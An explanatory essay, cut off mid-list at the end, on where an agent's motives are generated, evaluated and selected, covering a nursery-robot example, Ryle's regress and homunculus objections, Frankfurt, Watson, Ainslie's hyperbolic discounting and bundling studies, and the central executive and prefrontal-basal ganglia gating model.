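# Where an agent's motives are generated and evaluated: distributed architectures and the top-level controller

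## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Its motivational architecture is the arrangement of parts that gives it motives, weighs them and settles which one it acts on. Philosophers have treated the subject as a question about the will, psychologists as one about motivation and self-control, and engineers as the problem of building a machine that has several things to do and cannot do them all at once. In each field, some theories put a single controller in charge of the agent, while others spread the work over many parts. There is also a dispute over whether positing an inner controller explains how the agent makes up its mind or only moves the decision inside the controller, where it is harder to see.

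Take a robot that minds several babies in a nursery beside a ditch. Its battery is at 20 per cent and falling. One baby is crawling towards the ditch and another is hungry. The robot goes for the crawling baby and leaves the battery for later. Nobody told it, at that moment, to recharge, so the motive to recharge came from somewhere inside it, and something ranked that motive below the rescue. (The example adapts a research design from Beaudoin and Sloman's *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991), in which the nursemaid cannot move and the batteries that run down belong to the babies and their robot nannies.)

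In a simple robot, the origin of a motive is easy to find. A circuit compares the battery's charge with a threshold and issues the message "recharge" when the charge falls below it. The message is a motive, a specification of something to do, achieve, keep or prevent that tends to influence what the agent does. The circuit is a motive generator, a mechanism that produces new motives when its triggering conditions hold.

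In Beaudoin and Sloman's nursery, every signal carries an intensity, which its sender computes by a simple rule. A low-charge signal grows stronger as the charge drops, and a ditch signal grows stronger as the distance to the ditch shrinks. Suppose the minder's detectors work in the same way and produce 0.9 for the ditch, 0.5 for hunger and 0.3 for the battery. If a comparator passes on the largest number, the rescue wins. The designer, rather than any part of the robot, compared a baby's life with a flat battery when choosing the formulas that turn metres and percentages into numbers on one scale. A scale that makes the demands of different subsystems comparable is a common currency. One may not always exist. Beaudoin and Sloman argue that a goal that serves someone's health and a goal that serves their friendships can lack any shared measure, so that only a partial ordering is possible.

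A more elaborate robot could work out the ranking as it goes. It could reason that a flat battery would leave every baby unattended, which is worse than one late meal, but that the battery has half an hour left and the baby at the ditch has ten seconds. That reasoning treats importance and urgency separately, while the simple robot combines them in a single number.

### Four jobs, each central or distributed

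The example involves four processes. Generation produces motives. Evaluation scores a motive or an option, for instance by importance, urgency or expected reward. Selection determines which of several competing motives or actions controls behaviour. Revision changes the generators or the standards of evaluation, as when the robot raises its charge threshold after its battery has run flat twice.

Each of these four jobs can be done in one place or in many, independently of the other three. The simple minder has many generators, each of which scores its own motive, and one comparator that selects among them. Its opposite would be a robot in which a single timetable generates every motive ("feed at noon, charge at one") and the circuits for arm, wheels and brake inhibit one another until one of them controls the motors. Evaluation could also be done in one place, with the detectors sending raw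 readings to a single component that does all the scoring. Each detector could revise its own threshold from its own record, or one component could revise them all, or an engineer could do so from outside, leaving the robot with no revision of its own. Two options for each of the four jobs give sixteen designs, not counting mixed ones.

The question "is this agent centralised?" has no single answer, and people who seem to disagree about it may be thinking of different jobs, such as generating motives or selecting among them. Beaudoin and Sloman hold that human beings have many independent sources of motivation and no top-level goal from which all their other goals derive. This claim is about how motives are generated, so one component could still do all the selecting, as the nursemaid does in their nursery example.

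A controller is a component whose output directs what other components do. A top-level controller is a single component that makes the final decision about what the rest of the agent pursues. An arbitrator is a mechanism that picks among competing bids by a fixed rule and has no motives of its own. The minder's comparator is an arbitrator, and it is also a top-level controller because nothing can overrule it. A top-level controller therefore doesn't have to resemble an agent. A design without a top-level controller might still consist of a dozen modules that are each as clever as the whole.

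### Layers, and three meanings of "top"

Many designs group their control processes into layers, typically from fast reactions through planning to self-monitoring. Such a design is called a layered architecture. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) distinguishes three layers by what each can do.

In a reactive layer, every response happens as soon as its triggering condition holds, unless another reaction inhibits it. For example, the minder's wheels brake when the ditch sensor fires. One circuit can resolve a conflict by blocking another's output, but the layer cannot represent two possible actions and compare them before either happens. A deliberative layer can, because it has a memory in which it can build temporary structures, such as rival plans, and evaluate them in advance. The minder might compare feeding the hungry baby on the spot with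 carrying it to the charger and feeding it there. Because one planner has to serve many tasks, it can become overloaded, unlike circuits that each have a single task. The self-monitoring layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors, evaluates and partly controls the agent's own deliberation. In the minder, it would detect that the planner had spent a minute on the feeding rota while alarms accumulated, and would stop the planner.

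Sloman adds that a layer need not be a single mechanism and that some parts of the system do not belong to any one layer. Perception, for example, informs both reactions and plans. Motives can also arise in different parts of the system, so a diagram with self-monitoring at the top does not show where the agent's motives come from.

It also doesn't settle which part is in charge, because "top" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. A component may come last in the flow of information, receiving signals only after other parts have processed them. It may be the most abstract, working with descriptions like "too many tasks are failing" while lower parts work with wheel speeds. Or it may have final authority, so that its output prevails when components conflict. The minder's self-monitoring layer is both late and abstract. But if the designer has wired the ditch brake so that no command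 can release it, then a reflex at the bottom of the diagram has final authority at the edge of the ditch. The comparator in the simple minder also has final authority, although it handles nothing more abstract than three numbers.

There is some reason to keep the meanings apart deliberately. Sloman points out that higher layers, like the senior management of a large organisation, may receive only simplified and possibly misleading information about what happens below them. It is therefore not obvious that a higher layer should have the final say on every decision. The term "top-level controller" refers only to authority.

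### The regress of inner acts and inner agents

The oldest worry about inner controllers is that they explain nothing. Its classic statement concerns an inner act. Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the doctrine that a person acts voluntarily when a special mental event, a "volition", sets the muscles moving. He observed that nobody outside philosophy reports such events, and that even believers in them cannot tell how many they perform in reciting a nursery rhyme backwards. His regress argument goes further, since it would hold even if people did report them:

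1. An act is voluntary only if a volition caused it.
2. Volitions are themselves acts of the mind, and acts of the mind can be voluntary too. A person can concentrate on algebra on purpose.
3. Suppose the volition to pull a trigger was involuntary. Then the person could not help willing the pull, and it is absurd to call the pull voluntary.
4. Suppose instead that the volition was voluntary. Then by step 1 an earlier volition caused it, and a still earlier one caused that, without end.

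A defender can reply that "voluntary" and "involuntary" do not apply to volitions. Ryle answers that "virtuous" and "wicked" then presumably do not apply to them either, which is a problem for moralists who base praise and blame on acts of will. Replacing volitions with choices does not help. If an act is voluntary because someone chose it, and the choosing was also voluntary, then the person must have chosen to choose.

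Ryle thought the search for a hidden cause was a mistake from the start. A boy who ties a granny-knot where he should have tied a reef-knot is at fault if he knew how to tie a reef-knot and nothing prevented him. His teacher can establish both facts without asking about any event in the boy's mind.

The homunculus objection applies the same reasoning to an inner agent. A homunculus ("little man") is an inner agent posited to explain an ability that it must already have in full. If someone explains the minder's behaviour by saying that a controller inside it judged the rescue more important than the battery, then the controller must have a motive to keep babies safe, weigh that motive against another, and settle the conflict. Those are the abilities that needed explaining. If a smaller controller inside the first accounts for them, the same question applies to the smaller one. Lancaster University's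 *Homunculus problem* summarises the objection as "who or what controls the controller" and traces the picture to popular books of the 1920s and 1930s that drew the brain as a set of offices with little men at the machines.

The idea of a single controller is still attractive. In *The Self*, a draft chapter on how minds work, Marvin Minsky (2005) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that if a community of computers lives in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge". Minsky thinks the idea of a single Self survives partly because it stops people from asking hard questions. It lets them say that the Self looks out through the eyes and supplies our goals, without explaining how.

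How much the regress proves depends on the word "only" in step 1. If every settled conflict requires an earlier settling by something else, the series never ends, but it stops wherever a mechanism settles a conflict without deliberating. The minder's comparator, for example, passes on 0.9 and blocks 0.5 and 0.3 without anything else deciding that it should. Ryle thought this escape would embarrass moralists, but it is no problem for an engineer, since nobody needs to praise or blame a comparator. The regress therefore rules out a controller that needs everything the agent needs, but it does not rule out central control in general.

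### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this escape into a method in his book *Brainstorms* (1978) and restated it in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer starts with a task that seems to require a mind, such as understanding questions in English, and divides it among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. Dennett readily calls these subsystems homunculi. The programmer then divides each one into smaller, less clever homunculi, and continues until the remaining parts need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

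Applied to the minder, the method replaces "a controller that looks after the babies" with detectors, a planner and a comparator. It then splits the planner into a store of candidate plans and a route-finder, and reduces the route-finder to an arithmetic procedure that adds distances and compares the sums. No part at any stage has the whole robot's ability.

Dennett still thinks the approach is basically right, but he now regrets calling the group of homunculi a "committee", because the word suggests a cooperative bureaucracy with clear lines of reporting. He now believes that brain cells compete for the energy and raw materials they need, and that he stopped his regress at least one step too early. In his later work, the unintelligent parts are inside the neuron, among proteins and microtubules, and neurons themselves may need a description in terms of aims. Gessell and De Brigard (2018)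 see a bigger problem than Dennett does. In *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, they argue that the levels found by dividing a mind downwards from the person may not match those found by building upwards from neurons. This is a serious difficulty for explaining people, but much less of one for robots and programs, where engineers put adders and comparators at the bottom level.

### A test for inner controllers

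*The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, by Carrie Figdor, questions whether the inner parts must be simpler than the whole. The usual conditions are that the parts' abilities must differ from the ability they explain and be simpler than it, and that the division must continue until no intelligence is left. Figdor argues that science routinely does without these conditions. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Planets and atomic nuclei both rotate, and nobody finds the repetition empty, because equations of angular momentum define what counts as rotating at any size. She says psychology is acquiring equations of its own, including the drift-diffusion model, which represents a choice between two options as noisy evidence building up until it reaches one of two limits.

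Elliott Sober's *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (1982) had already identified the part of the objection that survives. If surgeons found a clever little man in someone's head, he might explain why that person sees this page now, but he could not explain what seeing is. The same is true of motives. "The controller judged the rescue more important" could be a true account of what the minder did this morning without explaining what it is for an agent to rank one motive above another.

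Figdor's examples suggest that it is acceptable for a theory to give a part the same ability as the whole if someone has specified how that ability works. Without a specification, the only sign of progress is that the part does less than the whole. We can therefore test any controller that a theory posits by asking whether it does less than the agent it explains and whether its workings are specified, at least well enough that someone could build it.

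The minder's comparator passes on both counts, while a component that "works out what matters most" fails on both. One awkward case in between is a full copy of the robot's program running inside the robot, which does as much as the whole but whose working is fully known. Failure means that the theory has assumed the ability to rank and choose among motives and has not yet explained it. It does not prove that the component is absent, as Sober's surgeons show.

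The regress returns most easily when an agent revises its standards, because the part that changes them seems to need standards of its own. Sloman considers the version in which meta-management needs meta-meta-management, and so on. He answers that the self-monitoring layer may be able to apply its methods to itself, so no new kind of layer is needed. He concedes that some processes must go unmonitored, because monitoring everything would start an endless series of monitors.

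Four questions locate the work in any agent, and the test then applies to whatever controller the answers turn up:

1. Where do motives arise?
2. Where does their evaluation take place?
3. Where do conflicts among them reach a settlement?
4. What can change the generators and the standards?

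## Accounts of the will: Frankfurt's levels and Ainslie's bargaining

One way to avoid Ryle's regress is to drop the premise that a voluntary act needs an earlier inner act to cause it, and to describe the will as a relation among a person's desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt did this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) with his own criticism of it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie also drops the premise, but in his account no desire has the authority to represent the person. He describes willpower as a kind of bargain between what someone wants now and what they will want later.

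### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it. Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move them if they acted. The will in this sense can differ from an intention. Someone may firmly intend to work and still go to bed because the desire to sleep is stronger.

People also have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt calls second-order desires. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to desire the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he can't. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt regards these volitions as essential to being a person and calls a creature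 without them a "wanton". Animals and very young children are wantons. An intelligent adult could be one too, since a wanton may plan carefully how to get what it wants and lacks only a preference about which of its desires prevails.

Frankfurt compares three addicts whose craving is equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always acts on the craving. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it, since he wants the craving to move him.

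Frankfurt's account places evaluation one level above the desires being evaluated, but the desire that leads to action is still selected at the lower level. The unwilling addict's second-order volition opposes his craving but has no effect on what he does, so the higher level is not a top-level controller. Its authority lies in making one of the conflicting desires his own. When the addict says that the force moving him is not his own, he is siding with one desire against another, and for Frankfurt the second-order volition makes that side his. This higher level may be unable to stop anything, whereas Sloman's meta-management, an engineered higher level, can at least stop a planner. For Frankfurt, a person has freedom of the will only when the two levels agree and do so not merely by luck.

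### Why a higher desire should count for more

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why the second-order volition should have this standing, since it is itself a desire. If a smoker's craving conflicts with his wish to be healthy, and he then wants the wish for health to win, he has added a third desire to the first two. He might also want to be the sort of person who doesn't fuss about his health. If he didn't care which of these second-order desires prevailed, he would be a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could take sides, but the same question would apply to that one.

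Frankfurt anticipated the objection that the orders of desire could continue without end. In the 1971 essay he says that only common sense and fatigue limit the number of orders, but that a decisive commitment can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. Someone who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly insist that no question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson thinks this is still arbitrary if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to consider higher orders. If commitment means something more, then it explains what the levels were supposed to explain. A person can also commit himself directly to a course of action, which is a first-order matter.

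Frankfurt returned to the problem and developed his idea further in "Identification and Externality" and "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) (Smith and Sayre-McCord 2014, *Desires and Beliefs*). The later essay compares commitment to checking a sum. A person who has added a column of figures could check the result, and then check the check. If he stops because he is confident that further checking would give the same answer, his stopping is not arbitrary. Similarly, a person is wholehearted when he backs a desire without reservation, believing that more reflection would not change his mind.

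This is a better answer than Frankfurt's 1971 answer because it gives a reason for stopping. It also weakens the case for levels, since a person can be confident that a verdict of any order would survive further thought. The comparison with checking a sum is imperfect, because a sum has a correct answer that the checker is trying to reach, whereas Frankfurt allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously and on any basis. A thoroughly indoctrinated person could have no reservations. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he adds in a footnote that the difficulty applies equally to his own theory.

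### Watson's two systems

That theory divides motives by their source. Watson takes from Plato the idea that judging something good is one source of motivation and appetite is another. His examples include a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do something they see no value in at all, rather than something whose small value is outweighed by other considerations. Upbringing can also produce such desires, as when someone has a lasting aversion to divorce but sees no justification for staying married.

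An agent's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with beliefs about the facts, yields judgments of the form "all things considered, the thing to do is this". The motivational system is whatever moves the agent to act. The two overlap heavily, because a value that never moved anyone to act would hardly be a value. But an agent can also be moved to do something they don't judge best, which makes unfree action possible. Watson would say that a kleptomaniac's theft is unfree because the desire to steal operates independently of the thief's judgment about what is worth doing.

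On this view, people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and may settle on one they had not wanted before. The second-order volition comes afterwards. Someone who judges that they ought to work has the same reasons to want to act on their desire to work. This seems to describe ordinary deliberation more accurately than Frankfurt's account, in which people choose among the desires they already have.

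Watson answers the regress by arguing that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others, so they can never step outside all of them. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere among the values, but not why the values it stops at deserve authority. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that without criteria for what makes a value rational, Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. The valuational system also does only moderately well on the test for inner controllers. It does less than the whole agent, since appetite can defeat it, but Watson's description takes the ranking of outcomes as given, so nobody could build the system from it.

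Watson himself raises a further difficulty, which is that some desires affect a person's judgment while they last, so that the thing wanted seems worth having only during the temptation. He identifies a person's values with what they would say in a cool moment free of self-deception. Someone who thinks at breakfast that drinking is a bad idea, and at four o'clock that today is an exception, has made two evaluations. Watson's definition gives the first one priority because it was made in a cool moment, but it doesn't explain how that evaluation could prevail at four o'clock.

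### Preferences that reverse with time

Ainslie's theory begins with this reversal. His book *Breakdown of Will* (2001) argues against the view that a governing faculty such as the ego evaluates future choices consistently over time. Ainslie (2005), in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, describes the conventional faculty as discounting for delay at a constant rate. A discount rate says how quickly a reward loses value as it recedes into the future, and a constant rate removes the same proportion of value for each unit of delay. Ainslie holds that people and animals discount along a hyperbola, which falls steeply at short delays and flattens out at long ones:

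V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of a reward, A its amount, D the delay before it arrives, and k a number that sets how steep the discounting is. Suppose k is 1 and a person must choose between 50 units and 100 units that arrive three steps later. When the smaller reward is ten steps away, it is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the larger. When the smaller reward is two steps away, both are worth about 16.7. When it is one step away, it is worth 25 and the larger 20, so the person takes the smaller. The preference reverses even though the rewards are the same and the person has learned nothing new. With a constant discount rate, the ratio between the two values would be the same at every distance, so the preference would never reverse.

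A review of *Breakdown of Will* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates the pattern with a man like the writer John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them by drinking in the afternoon. Ainslie would say that he has two interests, each a set of reward-seeking processes that dominates at a different distance from the reward. The interest in a productive evening dominates in the morning, but the interest in drinking dominates for a few hours before the evening. The first interest can survive only if something protects it during those hours.

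### One choice as a precedent

Now suppose the person faces three such choices, five steps apart, and has to settle all of them when the first small reward is one step away. The three smaller rewards are worth 25 + 7.1 + 4.2 = 36.3 and the larger ones 20 + 10 + 6.7 = 36.7, so the larger rewards narrowly win. In the first pair, the smaller reward is still worth 5 units more. The other two pairs are far enough off that the larger reward is worth more, by 2.9 and 2.5 units, and it takes both to outweigh the first.

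Nothing in ordinary life forces a drinker to settle three afternoons at once. Ainslie's proposal is that people produce the same effect by treating the present choice as a test case. If I drink today, I will probably drink tomorrow, so what is at stake this afternoon is the whole run of afternoons. The values of the possible series, seen from the first choice, show why he calls this bargaining:

| First choice | Next two choices | Value now |
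|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Larger | 41.7 |
| Larger | Larger | 36.7 |
| Smaller | Smaller | 36.3 |
| Larger | Smaller | 31.3 |

These values are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. The most attractive plan is to drink today and be sober from tomorrow, but it is available only if today's choice has no bearing on the later ones. If the later choices will match today's, the first and last rows are ruled out, and waiting has the higher value, 36.7 against 36.3.

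A person who drinks today can always tell himself that it was an exception, so it is not obvious why his later choices should match. Ainslie answers that expectations connect them. Someone who has lapsed has less reason to expect that he will hold out in future, so he expects to gain less from holding out tomorrow. The forecast becomes part of the incentive, and the resulting agreement is self-enforcing and needs no faculty of will. Peijnenburg, in *Shaping your past selves*, complements this by proposing that an act also shapes past behaviour. A tenth sober day makes the previous nine the start of a recovery, while a drink on the tenth makes them a short break.

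The connection has to be strong if the series is short. In the three-choice example, waiting loses 5 units on the first pair and can gain at most about 5.4 on the other two, so the person must believe that waiting today raises the chance of waiting later by about 93 percentage points. With ten choices in the series, about 33 points is enough. Timing matters even more. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, it is worth 50 units and the larger is worth 25. Even a person who was certain that every later choice would match today's would then need a series of 28 pairs for waiting to be worth more. A resolution is more likely to hold if the person makes it before the bottle is on the table.

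In terms of the four jobs, many reward-seeking processes generate motives, one discounting rule scores them, and the option with the highest value at that moment controls behaviour. This selection is as simple as the nursery robot's comparator. Revision consists largely of regrouping choices, so that one drink counts as an instance of a larger class. Ainslie's theory does better than Frankfurt's or Watson's on the test for controllers because its central step is arithmetic, but it assumes that all rewards are already on a common scale. Watson's squash player sees no value in hitting his opponent, whereas in Ainslie's account the urge must carry some positive reward to compete at all.

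### Experiments with bundled choices

The arithmetic predicts that people and animals will be more patient when one choice fixes a series of rewards, an arrangement experimenters call choice bundling. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested this on eight rats. One lever delivered 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar solution at once, depending on the session, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions each press produced a single reward, and in the other half it produced three of the chosen kind in successive six-second cycles.

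The rats chose the delayed reward more often when it came in threes. The difference appeared mainly at immediate amounts of 50, 75 and 100 microlitres, where neither lever was overwhelmingly attractive. It was statistically significant in both the first half of the experiment (F(1,7) = 31.9, p < 0.001) and the second (F(1,7) = 7.0, p = 0.03). The result can be explained without assuming that rats make resolutions, which is an advantage for a theory that builds willpower out of simpler parts. However, the apparatus bundled the rewards, and the rats only had to respond to the bundle.

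For *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) recruited 252 adults online, making it the largest human study of bundling they knew of. Each participant chose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 after a delay, and the program adjusted the delay until the two options seemed about equally good. In other rounds the same totals came in three or nine instalments. Earlier human experiments had increased the total along with the number of rewards, so their results could partly reflect people's tendency to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. On average, participants would tolerate a delay of 266 days for a single payment, 443 days per reward for bundles of three and 715 days for bundles of nine. The hyperbolic formula predicted these figures approximately. Its errors did not differ significantly from zero, but they varied so much between people that a stricter test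 could not show the predictions to be equivalent to the results. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to losses with 302 cigarette smokers and found that bundling had a larger effect on losses than on gains.

In all of these experiments, the experimenters bundle the choices. Ainslie's account of willpower requires people to do the bundling themselves, and the evidence that they do is more limited. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) describes two relevant experiments, one by Kirby and Guastello and one by Hofmeyr and colleagues, including Ainslie. Some participants made a series of choices freely, one at a time. Others chose just as freely, but the experimenters suggested to them that their first choice would usually predict the rest. For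 a third group, the first choice decided the whole series. According to the review, discounting fell with the suggestion and fell further when the first choice was binding. This is what we would expect if a prediction links choices less strongly than a rule does. However, Stein and Madden report that in Kirby and Guastello's study the effect of suggestion was significant for food but not for money. Hofmeyr and colleagues did find the effect for money, in smokers.

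### Doubts about the curve and about resolve

In a commentary on Ainslie's précis, the economists Glenn Harrison and Morten Lau questioned whether people discount hyperbolically at all. Many experiments offer a choice between an immediate payment and a later one. Participants may expect trouble collecting the later payment or doubt that it will arrive, and either would make them look impatient. Harrison and Lau recommend a front-end delay, which puts both payments in the future, and argue that people then discount at a more nearly constant rate. If they are right, the reversals that Ainslie's theory explains are partly a product of the method. Ainslie (2005), in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics*, acknowledged that some commentators still doubted hyperbolic discounting, but he did not abandon it.

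Bundling gives Ainslie some support, since a constant discount rate predicts no effect from it, and distrust of experimenters is unlikely to explain the effect in rats that had weeks of practice with the levers. It is weaker evidence for his particular curve, because simply giving extra weight to immediate rewards also produces reversals and bundling effects. Suppose someone counts every delayed reward at 40 per cent of its face value, however long the delay. That person prefers 50 now to 100 later, by 50 to 40. Offered two of each, with one of the 50s arriving now and everything else later, they prefer the 100s, by 80 to 70. Ainslie rejects models of this type because he thinks the hyperbola's relatively high tail is what gives distant rewards enough weight to motivate a bargain. Stein and Madden could not compare the two kinds of model, because their task measured only one delay for each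 person and bundle size.

Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, objects that Ainslie puts too much weight on discounting over time as the problem willpower has to solve. Another objection is that resolve often doesn't feel like bargaining. A person who gave up smoking years ago does not weigh a run of future cigarettes every time someone offers one. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, answers the second objection by counting the effortless habit as a success of resolve. Once someone sees each cigarette as a test case, their preference for abstaining can become so reliable that no struggle remains. This is plausible, but it makes Ainslie's theory harder to refute, because the theory now fits both people who bargain and people who don't appear to.

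His account also does not fully predict what people will choose. Smokers have a reason to do whichever they expect to do, abstain or smoke, so identical rewards can support either outcome. Ainslie accepts that prior incentives do not determine a unique preference. The outcome depends largely on which choices a person groups together, such as whether a cigarette at a wedding counts with the others, and the discounting formula does not explain how that grouping happens.

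In the same 2021 article, Ainslie distinguishes resolve from suppression, which means keeping attention away from a temptation or holding down its value while it is present. A smoker who looks away when cigarettes are passed around is not setting a precedent for later choices. Something other than bargaining between present and future choices has to direct his attention.

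## The central executive in psychology and what replaced it

Many cognitive psychologists would say that a smoker who looks away from the cigarettes is using his central executive. In their theories, this component directs attention, starts and stops mental activities, and holds back habits. The psychologists who introduced it said little about how it worked. Later researchers built models that specified mechanisms for parts of its job, and they disagree about whether the brain contains an executive.

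### A supervisor for non-routine action

People can perform many routine actions without attending to them. A driver can change gear, brake and follow a familiar road while talking to a passenger. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice (1986) proposed that each of these actions has its own schema, a learned program that controls it. A schema's activation rises when the sights and sounds that usually trigger it are present. Schemas that conflict, for example because they need the same limbs, inhibit one another. When a schema's activation passes a threshold, it takes control until it reaches its goal or a stronger competitor displaces it. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling. The selection of routine actions is therefore distributed across the schemas, with no separate component that makes the choice.

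A second component, the supervisory attentional system, adds activation to some schemas and inhibits others. Norman and Shallice thought people need it to plan, to troubleshoot, to carry out a new sequence of actions, to handle dangerous or technically difficult situations, and to overcome a strong habit or a temptation.

Suppose the driver normally goes straight on at a junction to reach her office, but today she means to turn right for the supermarket. The familiar view might give "straight on" an activation of 0.7 and "turn right" 0.4, so contention scheduling alone would take her to the office. If the supervisory system adds 0.4 to "turn right", that action wins by 0.8 to 0.7. If she is absorbed in the conversation and the extra activation never arrives, she drives straight on and notices a mile later. The supervisory system is therefore not a top-level controller, because it can only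 bias the competition and a strong enough habit can outweigh that bias.

Damage to the frontal lobes has some of the effects we would expect from losing such a system. The neurologist François Lhermitte (1983) described patients who picked up and used whatever objects he put in front of them, without being asked. Their routines seemed to work normally, but nothing inhibited them.

### Why critics saw a homunculus

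Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced the central executive in 1974 as part of their theory of working memory, the short-term memory in which people hold information while they use it. The theory had one store for speech-like material, another for visual and spatial material, and an executive that controlled both. In 1986 Baddeley adopted Norman and Shallice's supervisory system as his account of the executive. By then, experiments had revealed a good deal about the stores, for example that people can repeat back fewer long words than short ones. In the theory, the executive was responsible for most of what the stores could not explain.

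At the junction, the supervisory system would have to recognise that habit is about to produce the wrong turn, retrieve the intention to go shopping, give it priority over the habit, and find the schema that serves it. These abilities are most of what a theory of self-control should explain. The psychologist Alan Allport complained in 1993 that the central executive had "practically unconstrained explanatory powers", because a theorist could credit it with anything a person managed to do. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, wrote of its "magical and unexplained powers" in *Making Working Memory Work* (2003). Denis Buehler defends the idea in *The Central Executive System*, but even he concedes that for several decades the executive was mostly a placeholder.

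The supervisory system passes half of the test for inner controllers, since it does less than the whole person while contention scheduling handles the routine work. It fails the other half because nobody could have built it from Norman and Shallice's description.

The missing specification includes a rule for when to step in. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* compares two approaches. In the first, a higher system intervenes when a habitual response becomes inappropriate, but how it detects the problem is left open. In the second, the brain calculates the expected payoff from exerting control and allocates control accordingly. This replaces a judgment with a calculation, but the calculation needs a source of values for the possible outcomes.

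### What the gating model holds in memory

Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Banishing the Homunculus* (2006), tried to replace the executive with a computer model of two connected brain systems, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can hold information by continuing to fire after a stimulus has gone. The basal ganglia are a group of nuclei deep in the brain that researchers had studied mainly for their role in movement. In the model, they control when the information held in the prefrontal cortex changes.

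Hazy and colleagues explain the model with a task called 1-2-AX. A person watches a stream of numbers and letters and presses the right-hand key for a target and the left-hand key for everything else. If the last number was a 1, the target is an A followed by an X. If the last number was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. Other characters, such as C or 3, are distractors.

The person has to remember the number however much material comes in between, while repeatedly replacing the letter. These demands conflict because a C can overwrite the 1 if memory changes easily, but memory cannot store the A if it resists change. The model resolves the conflict with gates, which let a stimulus replace the contents of memory when open and preserve those contents when closed.

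The model divides the prefrontal cortex into "stripes", small and relatively isolated groups of neurons, each with its own gate, because with a single gate for the whole region, admitting the A would also expose the 1 to replacement. Hazy and colleagues estimate that a human brain may have as many as 20,000 stripes, although one version of their model has only four. Neurons within a stripe keep one another firing through excitation. Each neuron also has electrical currents that can switch between two stable states, one of which keeps it active.

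The contents of the stripes influence processing in the rest of the brain. While a stripe holds the 1, for instance, its activity favours the responses that are correct under the A-X rule. Hazy and colleagues regard this influence as the main source of the control that other theories attribute to an executive. Their model has no separate module that reads memory and controls the other parts.

### How a gate opens

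A gate is closed by default. One of the output nuclei of the basal ganglia fires continuously and inhibits the thalamus, a relay that would otherwise exchange excitation with the stripe. Opening the gate takes four steps:

1. A stimulus arrives. Neurons in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, receive signals about the stimulus and about what the prefrontal cortex already holds.
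2. Two populations of striatal neurons compete. "Go" neurons inhibit the output nucleus, while "NoGo" neurons act through another nucleus to keep it firing.
3. If the Go neurons prevail, the output nucleus falls silent and stops inhibiting the thalamus.
4. The thalamus and the stripe excite each other. This switches the stripe's neurons into their self-sustaining state, and they retain the pattern that the stimulus produced.

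The Go signal removes an obstacle but does not supply the content. A similar circuit controls movement. *Cognitive Control*, an essay on working-memory gating, points out that such a gate lets an animal consider an action without performing it.

Suppose the stream runs 1, C, A, X. The 1 triggers Go neurons for one stripe, which stores it. The C briefly activates the prefrontal cortex but triggers no Go neurons, so the 1 stays stored. A second stripe then stores the A. When the X appears, its combination with the stored 1 and A opens a gate in the motor system, and the model presses the right-hand key. If the first stripe had held a 2, the model would have pressed the left-hand key in response to the same A and X. The rule is spread over the connections that determine which combinations open which gates.

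This arrangement also makes it hard to say which part has final authority. The basal ganglia determine what enters the prefrontal cortex, but its contents help determine which gates the basal ganglia open next.

### How dopamine-like signals train the gates

The gates are useful only if the right Go neurons fire. Hazy and colleagues acknowledge that, without a way to learn this, the model would need an intelligent homunculus to operate the gates. Their solution relies on dopamine, which certain midbrain neurons release in bursts when an outcome is better than expected; the firing of these neurons dips when it is worse. In the model, a burst strengthens the connections that drove the Go neurons, and a dip strengthens those that drive the NoGo neurons. The two populations respond in opposite ways because they carry different dopamine receptors.

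Storing the 1 earns nothing at the time. Its benefit comes several items later, when the model answers correctly on an X, so a burst at that point might seem too late to strengthen the decision to store the 1. The model gets round the delay as follows:

1. Early in training, a gate happens to open when a 1 appears, and a stripe stores it.
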